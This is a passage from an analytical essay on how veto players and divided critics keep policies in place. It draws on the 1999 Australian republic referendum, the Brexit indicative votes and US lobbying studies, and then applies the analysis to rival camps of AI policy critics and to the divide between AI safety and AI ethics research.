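With more periods, this caution reinforces itself. If each side expects the other to resist change, a bad default will last longer, which gives both sides more reason to hold on to a good one. In Dziuda and Loeper's numerical example, both players prefer the same policy on average, one clearly and the other only slightly. Their real preferences conflict 34% of the time, but they vote against each other 77% of the time. If players are patient enough and their preferences differ enough, they almost never agree to a change,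 even though both would often gain from one. In the published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016) report that under certain conditions complete gridlock can arise even between people with arbitrarily similar preferences, if they are patient enough.

According to an earlier version by Dziuda and Loeper (2010), high thresholds make the problem worse because more people must agree and each of them has more reason to refuse. Dziuda and Loeper (2018), in *Dynamic Pivotal Politics*, applied the idea to models like Krehbiel's and found that the tendency to vote further apart grows as more consensus is required. They concluded that earlier work had underestimated how much checks and balances slow change.

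A threshold that applies in only one direction can backfire. US budget rules require 60% of the votes for some measures that would increase the deficit, but only a simple majority for measures that would reduce it. In the 2011 version, Dziuda and Loeper suggest that this rule may make deficits harder to cut, because supporters of spending resist a cut more strongly when they know it will be hard to reverse.

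A licence for AI models could run into the same difficulty. Someone who would accept a licence for the next year may oppose it if repealing it would need the consent of people who had always wanted one. This would be hard to confirm, because people who dislike the licence and people who only fear being stuck with it would both vote against it.

The result holds only if circumstances change in ways that alter what people want, since otherwise nobody would have a reason to return to the old policy. It also does not hold under simple majority rule when the same voter is always decisive, because she can restore the old policy whenever she likes and so loses nothing by trying the new one.

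The basic model also allows only two policies, so it leaves out compromises that might be easier to undo. *Gridlock and inefficient policy instruments* (Austen-Smith, Dziuda and colleagues, 2019) adds a third policy that is worse for everyone than the better intervention but easier to repeal. The reluctant side may accept it for that reason, and both sides can end up better off than without it. The paper cites the American commentator Jim Manzi, who in 2008 opposed a carbon tax partly because it would probably be "a one-way door". Austen-Smith and colleagues suggest that some Republicans may have preferred clumsier regulation of power plants because a later government could more easily remove it. This compromise works best when the sides are moderately far apart. If they are very close, they can agree on when to repeal the better policy, and if they are very far apart, they will disagree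 about repealing either.

### Do veto players slow reform in practice?

Tsebelis (1999), in *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies*, tested the theory on laws and decrees about working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries between 1981 and 1991. He treated the parties in government as the main veto players. He predicted that governments whose parties were further apart would pass fewer significant laws, and that governments that lasted longer or differed more from their predecessors would pass more.

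The results matched the predictions, but the data contained only 75 significant laws. Ganghof reports that the most ideologically diverse government produced on average only about one law fewer than a single-party government. The finding would not have been statistically significant without four exceptional governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom. Three of the four had been in office for a very long time, which gave them more time to pass laws.

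In *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*, Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) assembled a much larger dataset of about 5,600 reforms of social, labour, economic and tax policy in 13 countries from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s. They identified the reforms from more than 1,000 Economist Intelligence Unit country reports, which they checked against OECD surveys. Across all governments, the distance between the parties in office had no clear effect on the number of reforms.

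The distance between the parties did have an effect in *minimal winning cabinets*, coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. As that distance rose from its lowest to its highest level, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year to 14. The theory should work best here because every party in such a coalition has a veto. A coalition with more parties than it needs can outvote one of them, while a minority government needs help from the opposition.

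An effect found in only one group, after none was found overall, can be due to chance. But there was good reason to expect this one, and Tsebelis's smaller study had shown the same pattern. Even so, the evidence supports a narrower theory than the original. The larger study also found that governments introduced about 26% more reforms in years when the economy shrank, and that they introduced more reforms when their views were further from those of recent governments. A policy may therefore last because nobody has a pressing reason to change it, even where few people could block a change.

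### Who has a veto, and what do they want?

Veto players can be hard to identify, as the disagreement about minority governments shows. Tsebelis does not count opposition parties as veto players, even though a minority government needs some of their votes. He argues that such a government usually sits near the centre and can find a party on one side or the other that prefers its proposal to the status quo.

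Ganghof objects that opposition parties also care about elections and may not want to help a government succeed. Suppose the testing rule has a strictness of 2, the government wants 4 and the opposition wants 8. If the opposition cares only about policy, it will accept 4. If it fears it will lose votes by cooperating, it may demand at least 5, and the government will agree because 5 is closer to 4 than 2 is. If the opposition demands 7, the government will refuse, and the rule will stay at 2 although both sides think it too lax.

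Researchers can also easily find veto players after the event. Ganghof describes a study of pension reform in which the British government, normally a textbook case of concentrated power, made concessions to its critics. The researcher explained the concessions by dividing the government into several players. That explanation may be correct, but a researcher with enough freedom to divide and combine people can fit the theory to almost any outcome.

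Preferences are harder still to establish. Tsebelis's test relied mainly on experts' placements of parties on a general left-right scale, and those placements did not change over time. A party's position on that scale may be a poor guide to its view of a particular law on working hours. Ganghof therefore doubts that the test could have refuted the theory, since researchers would probably have blamed the scale if the prediction had failed. Angelova and colleagues used party manifestos, which change between elections, but they still had to reduce them to a single left-right position.

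People's preferences can also change while the vetoes stay the same. After the United States cut its tax rates in 1986, other countries followed, including Australia and New Zealand under left-wing governments that did not generally favour tax cuts for the rich. Ganghof attributes this to finance ministers changing their minds about what high rates would achieve. If potential opponents in the same country also changed their minds, their vetoes would no longer have blocked the cuts.

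Researchers therefore need evidence of what people wanted, separate from the outcome. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons provided some, because delegates could see which wording Russia rejected. When a policy survives without anyone openly refusing a change, it is much harder to show that a veto protected it.

### The case for making policies hard to change

A government can make believable promises when its policies are hard to change. A company has more reason to spend years preparing for a testing rule if it expects the rule to last. Tsebelis cites research by Witold Henisz, using data from a long period, which found higher investment and growth where the political system could not easily change the rules of the economy. This is a correlation, and countries with stable rules may have other advantages. But even an imperfect rule is easier to plan around than one that keeps changing.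 Policies also need time to work before anyone can judge them.

Vetoes can also protect minorities from a temporary majority. James Madison argued that the more two legislative chambers differed from each other, the less likely they would be to combine for a bad purpose. Alexander Hamilton defended the presidential veto, arguing that without it the legislature could gradually strip the president of authority. On this view, a law that only a bare majority supports should often wait.

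Whether a veto protects a minority depends on what is already in force. Obstacles to change help preserve civil rights that are established in law, but they also preserve a small minority's control of the government where it exists, as in South Africa under apartheid. Tsebelis takes no side on whether stability is generally good, and expects people to favour it when they like the status quo. The theory predicts that countries with many veto players will tend to keep their deficits at existing levels, whether high, as in Italy, or low, as in Switzerland.

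Stability in the law can also shift decisions to judges and officials, who have more freedom to interpret existing laws when legislators cannot agree to overrule them. Practice may therefore change while the text stays the same. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, whose work Tsebelis discusses, prefers a system between the American and British ones. He proposes a parliament with a senate that can block only some decisions, and referendums that one government calls and a later government holds.

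## Does division among opponents keep a policy in place?

When a proposal for change fails, we cannot tell from the result alone whether supporters of change were divided or too few. Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic is a useful test because researchers surveyed voters just after the ballot and asked which arrangement they wanted.

### Australia's vote on a republic

The British monarch is Australia's head of state, represented there by a governor-general. In polls throughout the 1990s, voters favoured a republic by roughly two to one, with about a quarter undecided. John Howard, who became prime minister in 1996, opposed a republic, but his own side was divided. To defuse the issue before the election, he had promised a convention, followed by a referendum if the convention agreed on a workable proposal.

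Higley and McAllister (2002), in *Elite division and voter confusion*, describe what followed. The convention met for two weeks in February 1998 with 152 delegates, half elected by post and half appointed by governments. The main struggle was among republicans. Some wanted the people to elect the president, as most voters did according to the polls. Others wanted Parliament to choose, because they feared an elected president would become a rival to the prime minister. The supporters of direct election were few, badly organised and divided among themselves, and they lost in the early rounds. The convention then recommended a president chosen by Parliament, with 73 delegates for, 57 against and 22 abstaining. Only 48% of the delegates had supported this version, but Howard announced the same day that he would put it to the voters.

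Only the government can start a constitutional amendment in Australia, and it also writes the question. Howard's first draft asked about a president appointed by two thirds of Parliament but did not mention that the Queen would be replaced. Republicans protested, including senior ministers in his own cabinet. Howard also lacked a majority in the Senate, which had to approve the wording, so he added the Queen's replacement to the question. His control over the agenda was therefore limited, and the convention, not Howard, had removed direct election from the choice.

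On 6 November 1999, 54.9% voted No. An amendment needs a national majority and a majority in at least four of the six states, and this one won neither. According to the Australian Electoral Commission's *Key results*, only the small territory around the capital, Canberra, voted Yes.

The survey asked voters for their first choice among three arrangements.

| First choice | All voters | Yes voters | No voters |
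|---|---|---|---|
| President elected by the people | 55% | 60% | 49% |
| President appointed by Parliament | 21% | 39% | 3% |
| Keep the Queen and governor-general | 24% | 1% | 48% |

Half of these respondents had voted Yes, compared with 45.1% in the referendum, so the sample contains slightly too many republicans. Weighting Yes and No voters to match the referendum result raises support for the monarchy to 27% and lowers support for direct election to 54%. Either way, the monarchy was the first choice of about a quarter of voters, yet it won.

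The case closely resembles the earlier licence and audit example, in which only the less popular reform came to a vote. Nearly everyone who preferred a president chosen by Parliament voted Yes, and nearly every monarchist voted No. The supporters of direct election decided the outcome, and after weighting they split almost evenly. Direct-election supporters who voted No made up about 27% of all voters. If one in five of them had voted Yes, the proposal would have won a national majority, though perhaps not a majority in enough states to pass.

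Direct election was also the first choice of more than half of all voters, so on these figures it was the Condorcet winner, whatever people's second choices were. But 54% is a narrow majority, and no campaign had tested that support. Monarchists and supporters of a president chosen by parliament would probably have united against a directly elected one. Only eight of the 44 amendments put to Australians in the twentieth century passed, and all eight were uncontroversial.

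Higley and McAllister also tested other explanations. They used the survey to estimate what distinguished monarchists from three kinds of republican: those who wanted a directly elected president but voted Yes, those who wanted one and voted No, and those who were happy for Parliament to choose. Attitudes to the link with Britain were the most consistent influence on how people voted. But the link made no clear difference for the republicans who voted No, which is good evidence that they were not secretly monarchists.

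That group did know less about the constitution than other voters and trusted the government less. Only about half the electorate understood how the governor-general is appointed. The No campaign attacked the proposal as a "politicians' republic" and told "real democrats" to hold out for a directly elected president. Its official committee, which shared A$15 million of public money with the Yes committee, included two prominent supporters of direct election. Voters' distrust and confusion therefore contributed to the No vote partly through the split among republicans, because the campaign gave them a reason to vote No without giving up on a republic.

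A single survey after the vote cannot fully separate these causes. Some people may have decided to vote No for other reasons and then adopted the campaign's argument. Support for a republic jumped by ten points at the start of 1999, then fell steadily, ending below support for the monarchy in the last two polls. Republicans had disagreed about the presidency all along, so the disagreement alone does not explain the fall. The campaign may have made the disagreement matter more, or changed some people's minds about a republic.

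### Eight options and no majority

Australians could vote on only one version of change, but on 27 March 2019 members of the British House of Commons voted on eight options for Brexit and rejected them all. The options ranged from leaving the European Union (EU) without a deal to cancelling departure if that was the only way to avoid leaving without a deal. Members could support as many options as they liked, and the results were not binding.

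A referendum to confirm any deal received the most support, with 268 votes, according to Thimont Jack's *The winners, losers and ones to watch from the Brexit indicative votes*. Common Market 2.0, which would have kept Britain in the EU's single market and in a customs union with the EU, received 188 votes, with 283 against and 167 abstentions. Cabinet ministers were told to abstain throughout.

These votes did not settle whether there was a Condorcet winner, an option that could beat each of the other seven one-to-one. A member could reject an acceptable compromise in the hope of something better, so a Condorcet winner could still fail. Researchers who used the votes to look for one reached different answers.

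List and Spiekermann, of the London School of Economics, tried to arrange members along a single line so that the supporters of each option sat next to one another. They found a line that fitted 511 of the 602 members who voted on at least one option. The group in the middle supported Common Market 2.0, a customs union and Labour's own plan. If members also ranked the options by distance along this line, Black's theorem implies that such a compromise would have beaten every other option. But 91 members did not fit the line, and the ballots recorded only which options members would accept, not how they ranked them. List and Spiekermann also point out that some votes were tactical or followed party instructions. In a second round on 1 April, 550 of 604 members fitted a single line, but all four options failed again, including two that the middle group supported.

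Sayer (2019), in *What They Don't Want*, simulated one-to-one contests by placing the eight options and the government's deal on a scale from more Brexit to less. Common Market 2.0 beat every rival when the options were evenly spaced, and a customs union did when the spacing was fitted to the actual votes. In both versions, Sayer assumed that each member would choose the option closer to them on the scale. Barring ties, that assumption guarantees a Condorcet winner, so the simulation can suggest which compromise might have won but cannot rule out a cycle.

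Tyson's analysis for VoxEU left open the possibility of a cycle in which the government's deal beats no deal, remaining in the EU beats the deal, and no deal beats remaining. Whether the deal would have beaten remaining depended largely on the many MPs, mostly Labour loyalists, who had supported none of these three outcomes in the votes Tyson used. Overall, the votes suggest that some compromise could have beaten its rivals, but nobody asked MPs for the rankings that would prove it.

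When all the options failed, the government's plan did not take effect. That plan, a withdrawal agreement with the EU, needed the approval of the Commons, and MPs had rejected it by 432 votes to 202 in January. Under EU law, a country that has given notice leaves when the notice period ends, with or without an agreement, unless it withdraws the notice or the other member states agree to extend it. The default was therefore to leave without a deal, which Thimont Jack identifies as the least popular option on 27 March. MPs could vote against leaving without a deal, but this did not change the law.

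The government and the EU repeatedly postponed the deadline, and Britain left in January 2020 under a revised agreement rather than without a deal, after an election had given the government a large majority. Division in the Commons prolonged EU membership by some months but did not prevent Britain from leaving. Tyson suggests why the threat of no deal did not force an earlier decision. A large majority preferred the deal to no deal, yet the deal failed three times, so many members evidently did not believe that rejecting it would mean leaving without one.

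### When both extremes reject the middle

In Australia, monarchists voted No alongside people who thought the proposed republic did not go far enough. Legislators form similar alliances. In early 2019, the US House of Representatives voted on a bill to prevent a partial government shutdown. Republicans opposed it because it did not fund a border wall, and some left-wing Democrats opposed it because it did not cut enough funding for border detention.

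In a simple model, opponents who want to move a policy in the same direction should not block a change because they disagree about how far to go. Suppose a policy stands at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a bill would move it to 5. A member who wants 9 is closer to 5 than to 2, so she should vote for the bill, as should every moderate. If she votes against it, she must be doing something other than comparing the bill with the status quo. She may be holding out for a stronger bill later, or showing her voters that she doesn't compromise. When opponents want to move the policy in opposite directions, everyone votes sincerely for the option closer to what they want.

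Standard statistical methods handle such votes poorly because they assume that the probability of voting Yes either rises or falls steadily from left to right. A left-wing Democrat who often votes with Republicans therefore looks like a moderate. One widely used method placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez among the most conservative tenth of House Democrats, although she has a reputation as one of the most left-wing.

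Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2023), in *Ends Against the Middle*, adapted a model from psychology that allows Yes votes to peak in the middle. It starts with four possible responses: No because the bill is too far right, Yes from the left of the bill, Yes from the right of it, and No because the bill is too far left. Researchers see only a Yes or a No, so the model adds the two Yes probabilities together and does the same for No. Let *d* be the distance between a member's position and the point where support for the bill is highest, with a minus sign if she is to its left. The probability of a Yes vote is then A / (A + B), where

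- A = e^(α(*d* − τ)) + e^(α(2*d* − τ))
- B = 1 + e^(3α*d*)

α measures how closely the vote follows ideology, and τ sets how far support extends on either side of the peak. With α = 1 and τ = −1, a member at the peak has a 73% chance of voting Yes. The chance falls to 29% two units away in either direction and to 12% three units away. If a bill's peak lies far outside the range of actual members, only one side of the curve applies, and the model gives almost the same answer as standard models. The data therefore determine whether members at both ends voted against those in the middle.

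Duck-Mayr and Montgomery applied the model to 846 votes by 438 members of the 2019–2020 House. Nearly 17% of all roll calls showed the pattern. In the House and Senate between 2007 and 2020, the share ranged from about one in ten to one in three. The new estimates also put Ocasio-Cortez and her allies at the left end of the House, which fits their public statements.

The exact positions depend on the shape of the curve researchers choose. A rival model in *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (2023) placed several Democrats closer to the centre. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model also allows for only one dimension of disagreement. In simulations, an ordinary second issue did not distort its estimates, but they accept that the model could misclassify weak party loyalty as ideology if loyalty declines towards the extremes. They therefore checked members' stated reasons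 for some of the votes.

Votes of this kind don't always protect the status quo. The two ends together were still a minority in 2019, so the House passed the bill to prevent a shutdown. But party leaders may drop a bill that they expect both ends to defeat, and it then never appears in the voting record. The 17% therefore measures how often the alliance forms in recorded votes. The alliance may keep a policy in place more or less often than that.

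### How often does the status quo win?

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) covers more ordinary disputes than referendums and parliamentary crises, which attract attention because they are unusual. It follows a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were working in Washington between 1999 and 2002, tracking each for four years and drawing on interviews with more than 300 lobbyists and officials. Policy changed on about 40% of the issues, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in success.

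Baumgartner and colleagues see a strong bias towards the status quo. Yackee (2010), reviewing their book, asked whether change on 40% of issues within four years might instead show that policy changes often. The figure is not enough to tell, because nobody knows how often policy would have changed without the bias. Pacific Standard's *K Street and the Status Quo* attributes the lack of change on the other 60% to opposing lobbies blocking each other, but some of those proposals may have failed because hardly anyone in government paid attention to them.

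The same data allow a rough check on whether challengers usually lose because they are divided. In *Advocates and Interest Representation in Policy Debates*, Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues (2010) grouped everyone who sought the same outcome on an issue into a "side". They counted 214 sides on the 98 issues; 133 wanted change and 81 defended the status quo. The typical issue had two sides, one seeking a particular change and one opposing any change. So in most of these disputes, a split among critics was not necessary for the status quo to survive. The method could miss some splits, since a side counted as a challenger even if it offered no clear alternative.

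Hojnacki and colleagues estimated each side's chance of getting at least part of what it wanted within four years, allowing for resources, allies and opposition.

| Who made up the side | Defending the status quo | Seeking change | Seeking change, with the administration opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly business | 86% | 52% | 16% |
| Mainly citizen groups | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| A mix of both | 58% | 21% | 5% |

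Opposition from the president's administration was associated with a drop in the chance of change much larger than the difference between having business allies and having citizen allies. This fits the theory of vetoes better than the theory of divided critics. The last row shows that agreement across a wide range of groups did not make success more likely, which is surprising because political scientists had expected alliances between unlikely partners to do well. Hojnacki and colleagues suspect that such alliances form on issues that matter less to their members, so broad support may be shallow, but they had no data on priorities to test this. The model covers only 122 sides, and the estimated disadvantage of mixed sides could be due to chance.

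### When commenters agree about a draft rule

Federal agencies in the United States must publish most new regulations in draft and invite comments. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019) explains that anyone may comment, but the agency need not change anything in response. The agency therefore sets the agenda, and its draft normally becomes law unless somebody persuades it to make changes. If division among critics protects a policy, we would expect agencies to change their drafts less when commenters disagree with each other.

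Golden (1998), in *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process*, examined eleven rules from three agencies and found that agencies were more likely to alter a draft when commenters agreed with one another. Golden saw no undue influence from business. With only eleven rules, however, a few unusual cases could have shaped the result.

Yackee and Yackee (2006) used a larger sample of more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and that their influence grew with their share of the comments. This is weaker evidence that agreement matters, because companies can submit most of the comments on a rule and still want different things from it.

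At a later stage, the White House budget office reviews important rules before agencies issue them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 such reviews. They expected lobbying to work best when groups agreed, and found that rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. A group may therefore do better when it faces no opposition, but the type of group also seems to matter.

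In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, the political scientist Maraam Dwidar said she had found that agencies respond especially well to coalitions of different kinds of organisation. This seems to conflict with the lobbying study, in which mixed sides did poorly, possibly because organisations in a coalition have chosen to work together, whereas members of a "side" wanted the same outcome but may never have spoken to each other.

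All these studies compare rules that differ in many ways besides how much commenters agreed. If a draft contains an obvious mistake, everyone will ask for the same correction, and the agency might have made it after a single letter. Groups may also comment together mainly when they expect to win. The studies show that agreement and change often go together. To show that agreement causes change, researchers would need cases in which something unrelated to the rule united or divided the commenters.

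### When division helps the challengers

Some evidence suggests that division among opponents can make concessions more likely. Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, found that governments made concessions more often to separatist movements split into rival organisations than to united ones, and that the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive a concession. A government facing several factions can offer a limited reform that satisfies the moderates and isolates the rest. It may also use small concessions to find out what each faction would accept.

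These concessions did less to end the dispute than concessions to united movements did. A divided movement may therefore be more likely to win a first concession, but have more trouble reaching a settlement. Factors other than division may also explain the concessions. Larger and older movements have had more time to split and to win concessions, and a concession can split a movement between those who accept it and those who do not. Separatists can also put pressure on a government in ways that voters and lobbyists usually cannot, such as strikes or violence, which gives the government a reason to offer something even when nobody can negotiate for the whole movement.

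Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers randomly assign who reads about a divided movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with nearly 2,800 people, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, and some also read about a radical group in the same movement. The moderate group gained support when the radical group used tactics such as destroying property, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

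*The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out. The two results are compatible if a radical group loses support while making moderate groups look better. Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to conclude that reading about radical tactics changed their opinions. But they gave their views shortly after reading, and none of them had the power to change a policy. In Australia, most voters already wanted a republic, so greater sympathy for the moderate republicans would have changed the referendum result only if it had persuaded supporters of direct election to vote for a president chosen by Parliament.

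## What do critics of AI policy disagree about?

Some critics of AI policy think governments let companies build dangerous systems, while others think governments already interfere too much. They have less in common than Australia's republicans, who agreed that the Queen should no longer be head of state. Which critics could unite behind a replacement policy depends on what each would accept instead of the status quo. In the United States, the status quo is that companies test their models under the voluntary scheme of September 2026, need no federal licence to train them and may publish the weights.

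### Five camps

Some critics want companies to stop developing the most capable AI models. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. The institute expects human extinction if anyone uses methods like today's to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, concludes that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, because rules on deploying finished models would not be enough.

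Critics who favour a pause disagree about who should stop first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, favours pausing AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, research would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but objects to campaigns that mainly ask companies to stop unilaterally, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional unilateral pause, in which one company stops but resumes if its rivals don't follow.

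Others want to slow development without halting it. Amodei (2026), who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposes a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside tests and independent evaluators inside companies. It would also limit how fast AI could help build its successors. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary.

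A third camp prioritises present harms and corporate power. The AI Now Institute, a research group, calls the dispute over AI "a fight about power, not progress". *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the institute's report, includes a road map for campaigners. Its targets include data centres that strain local water and electricity supplies, and software that uses personal data to set prices and wages.

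Defenders of open weights want anyone to be able to run and modify powerful models. In July 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, published a letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. More than 100 companies signed it, including Google and Microsoft, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026), a group at Georgia Tech that studies internet policy. The AI Daily Brief reported that some critics of Amodei's position on open models saw concentrated power as the real danger. This camp defends the status quo in federal law but criticizes companies that keep their weights private.

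Finally, some people think regulation itself is the danger. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) says an effective pause would require "systematic surveillance and control of ICT [information and communications technology] capabilities worldwide". People in this camp can also point to June 2026, when the government asked companies in an executive order to let it review new models, and promised that this would not become a licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the restriction later that month.

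These camps overlap, and other researchers divide them differently. For *AI at the Brink*, Carvão, Ancheva and Atir (2025) interviewed 49 people, about half from Congress and half from the AI industry, and identified six groups. They put everyone concerned with long-term risk in one group and people who see AI mainly as a matter of national security in another. They also found that one company can include people from several groups.

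### Which camps could combine?

The table compares each pair of camps. The last two columns are mostly inferences from what the camps have published, because few writers say how they would rank a compromise against the status quo.

| Pair | Split | First camp would probably rank below the status quo | Second camp would probably rank below the status quo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop / pace | Same-direction | A testing law that overrides stronger state rules | A pause without China |
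| Stop / present harms | Same-direction | Worker protections in return for unlimited data centres | A slowdown that the leading companies police |
| Stop / open weights | Opposite-direction | A right to publish any model that passes a test | A pause that restricts who may hold a model |
| Stop / less regulation | Opposite-direction | A ban on state limits | A pause with worldwide monitoring of computers |
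| Pace / present harms | Same-direction | Liability for harm even when a company took reasonable care | Evaluators whom the companies choose and pay |
| Pace / open weights | Opposite-direction | A right to publish weights untested | Tests that only large companies can afford |
| Pace / less regulation | Opposite-direction | A ban on state rules with no federal rules | Compulsory government review before release |
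| Present harms / open weights | Same-direction | Open release with no liability for the developer | Liability for whatever users do with a model |
| Present harms / less regulation | Opposite-direction | A ban on local limits on data centres | Rules on how companies use AI to set wages |
| Open weights / less regulation | Same-direction | Lighter rules for closed models only | Subsidies for open models |

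The evidence is best for how those who want to stop AI development and the more moderate group that wants to pace it view each other's proposals. Lifland calls Amodei's plan a step in the right direction, which suggests a preference for it over the voluntary scheme. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. This resembles the earlier example of licences and audits, in which supporters of one reform would accept the other, but not vice versa. If a pause were the only proposal put to a vote, supporters of pacing might help defeat it.

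Critics disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* quotes a claim that even people concerned only with catastrophic risk should oppose a pause, and replies that people propose pauses because they find milder policies inadequate.

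Critics can find a policy inadequate and still prefer it to the status quo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" but agrees with Amodei that a federal law should let states go further and should leave companies liable for harm. Amadori thinks an earlier plan of Amodei's failed to address catastrophic risks at all. Someone with that view might still vote for the plan, or might oppose it for fear that a weak law would reduce pressure for a strong one.

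Supporters of pacing and critics of corporate power both want outside checks, but disagree about who should control them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's proposals may be good, but thinks they all benefit Anthropic. Bank supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Voluntary evaluators at an AI company would have neither advantage. If they earned a fifth of what its employees earn, they would eventually apply for jobs there, and if they earned as much, the money would come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf was writing in September about a voluntary commitment. The law Amodei proposed in November would meet part of this objection, but the evaluators' independence would still depend on who paid them.

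Camps that disagree about regulation may agree on other policies. The AI Now Institute points out that free-market groups and progressive organisations both criticise tax breaks for data centres. It also describes a consumer group in Indiana that called for a moratorium on large new data centres because of their costs to local people. Someone who fears superintelligence could support the same moratorium because it would slow AI development. Whether two camps want opposite changes therefore depends on the policy.

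### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics who put present harms first often object to talk of catastrophe itself. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, call this the distraction argument: talent, money and attention are limited, so devoting them to unlikely disasters leaves less for harms that people already suffer, especially in marginalised communities.

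The argument returned in autumn 2026 as company leaders' warnings grew louder. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argued that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, Mills (2026) reported a similar complaint from Wharton professor Ethan Mollick.

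Some critics add that companies spread these warnings to distract the public or to win rules that keep out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the leaders who give the warnings were giving them before they had AI companies. Independent experts are worried too. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics without company ties. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research.

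This is good evidence that companies did not invent the concern. It doesn't answer Mollick's complaint, because a sincere warning can take attention from other problems as easily as a cynical one. To settle that, we would need to know whether present harms get less coverage and funding when catastrophic risk gets more. Present harms might also get more, if warnings of extinction make people more interested in AI generally.

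The argument can still affect how people rank policies. Someone who accepts it might oppose a testing law that she considers harmless, because passing it would take time that Congress could spend on wages or surveillance.

### How separate are safety and ethics researchers?

Academic research on AI risk is similarly divided. AI safety researchers mostly study how to keep capable systems reliable and under control, while AI ethics researchers mostly study fairness, accountability and harm to people now. Critics of corporate power are a separate group from the ethics researchers. The AI Now Institute complains that both technical accounts of bias and warnings of extinction are often remote from people's material lives.

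Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. Of the 6,442 that remained, 45% matched only safety terms, 46% only ethics terms and about 10% both. They labelled authors in the same way and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

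That figure probably overstates the separation. If two people write a safety paper together, it counts towards labelling both of them as safety researchers, so co-authors will tend to share a label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also removes this built-in similarity, so the check can't rule it out as a cause. The analysis covered authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them had matched terms from both lists.

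About 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Roytburg and Miller therefore call these connections fragile, but removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one field only from 83.1% to 85.8%.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, identified the ethics and safety communities by where they publish. For ethics, they used all 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences since 2018. Safety research has no equivalent conferences, so they gathered 1,780 papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They then used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

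On this measure, 95.4% of safety and ethics papers neither attacked the other field's approach nor tried to connect the two fields to any real extent, though 40% of safety papers and 25% of ethics papers mentioned the other field at least once. Only 32 papers mainly attacked the other field's approach, and ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do so (1.48% against 0.34%). Another 59 papers tried to connect the two fields while taking their disagreements seriously, and safety papers were more likely to do this.

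Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the large group "disengaged" and describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores cannot show whether it is deliberate. A paper on making image recognition more robust may have no reason to discuss ethics. The scores are also uncertain. Human and model ratings at first agreed only moderately, and agreement later improved partly because researchers revised their own ratings after reading the model's reasons.

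AI ethics and AI safety share more concerns than one would guess from their citations. Researchers in both fields study how to explain a system's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what they should, and how governments can oversee AI, but the two groups often want different things from this work. On open weights, for example, ethics papers emphasise accountability, while safety papers emphasise misuse.

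The two fields engage each other most directly over how AI should learn human values. About a third of the papers that attacked the other field discussed this, as did about a quarter to a third of those that tried to connect the fields, but only a tenth of the disengaged papers did. Some researchers use safety methods to decide whose values a system should follow. Others doubt that anyone can combine contested values into a single target.

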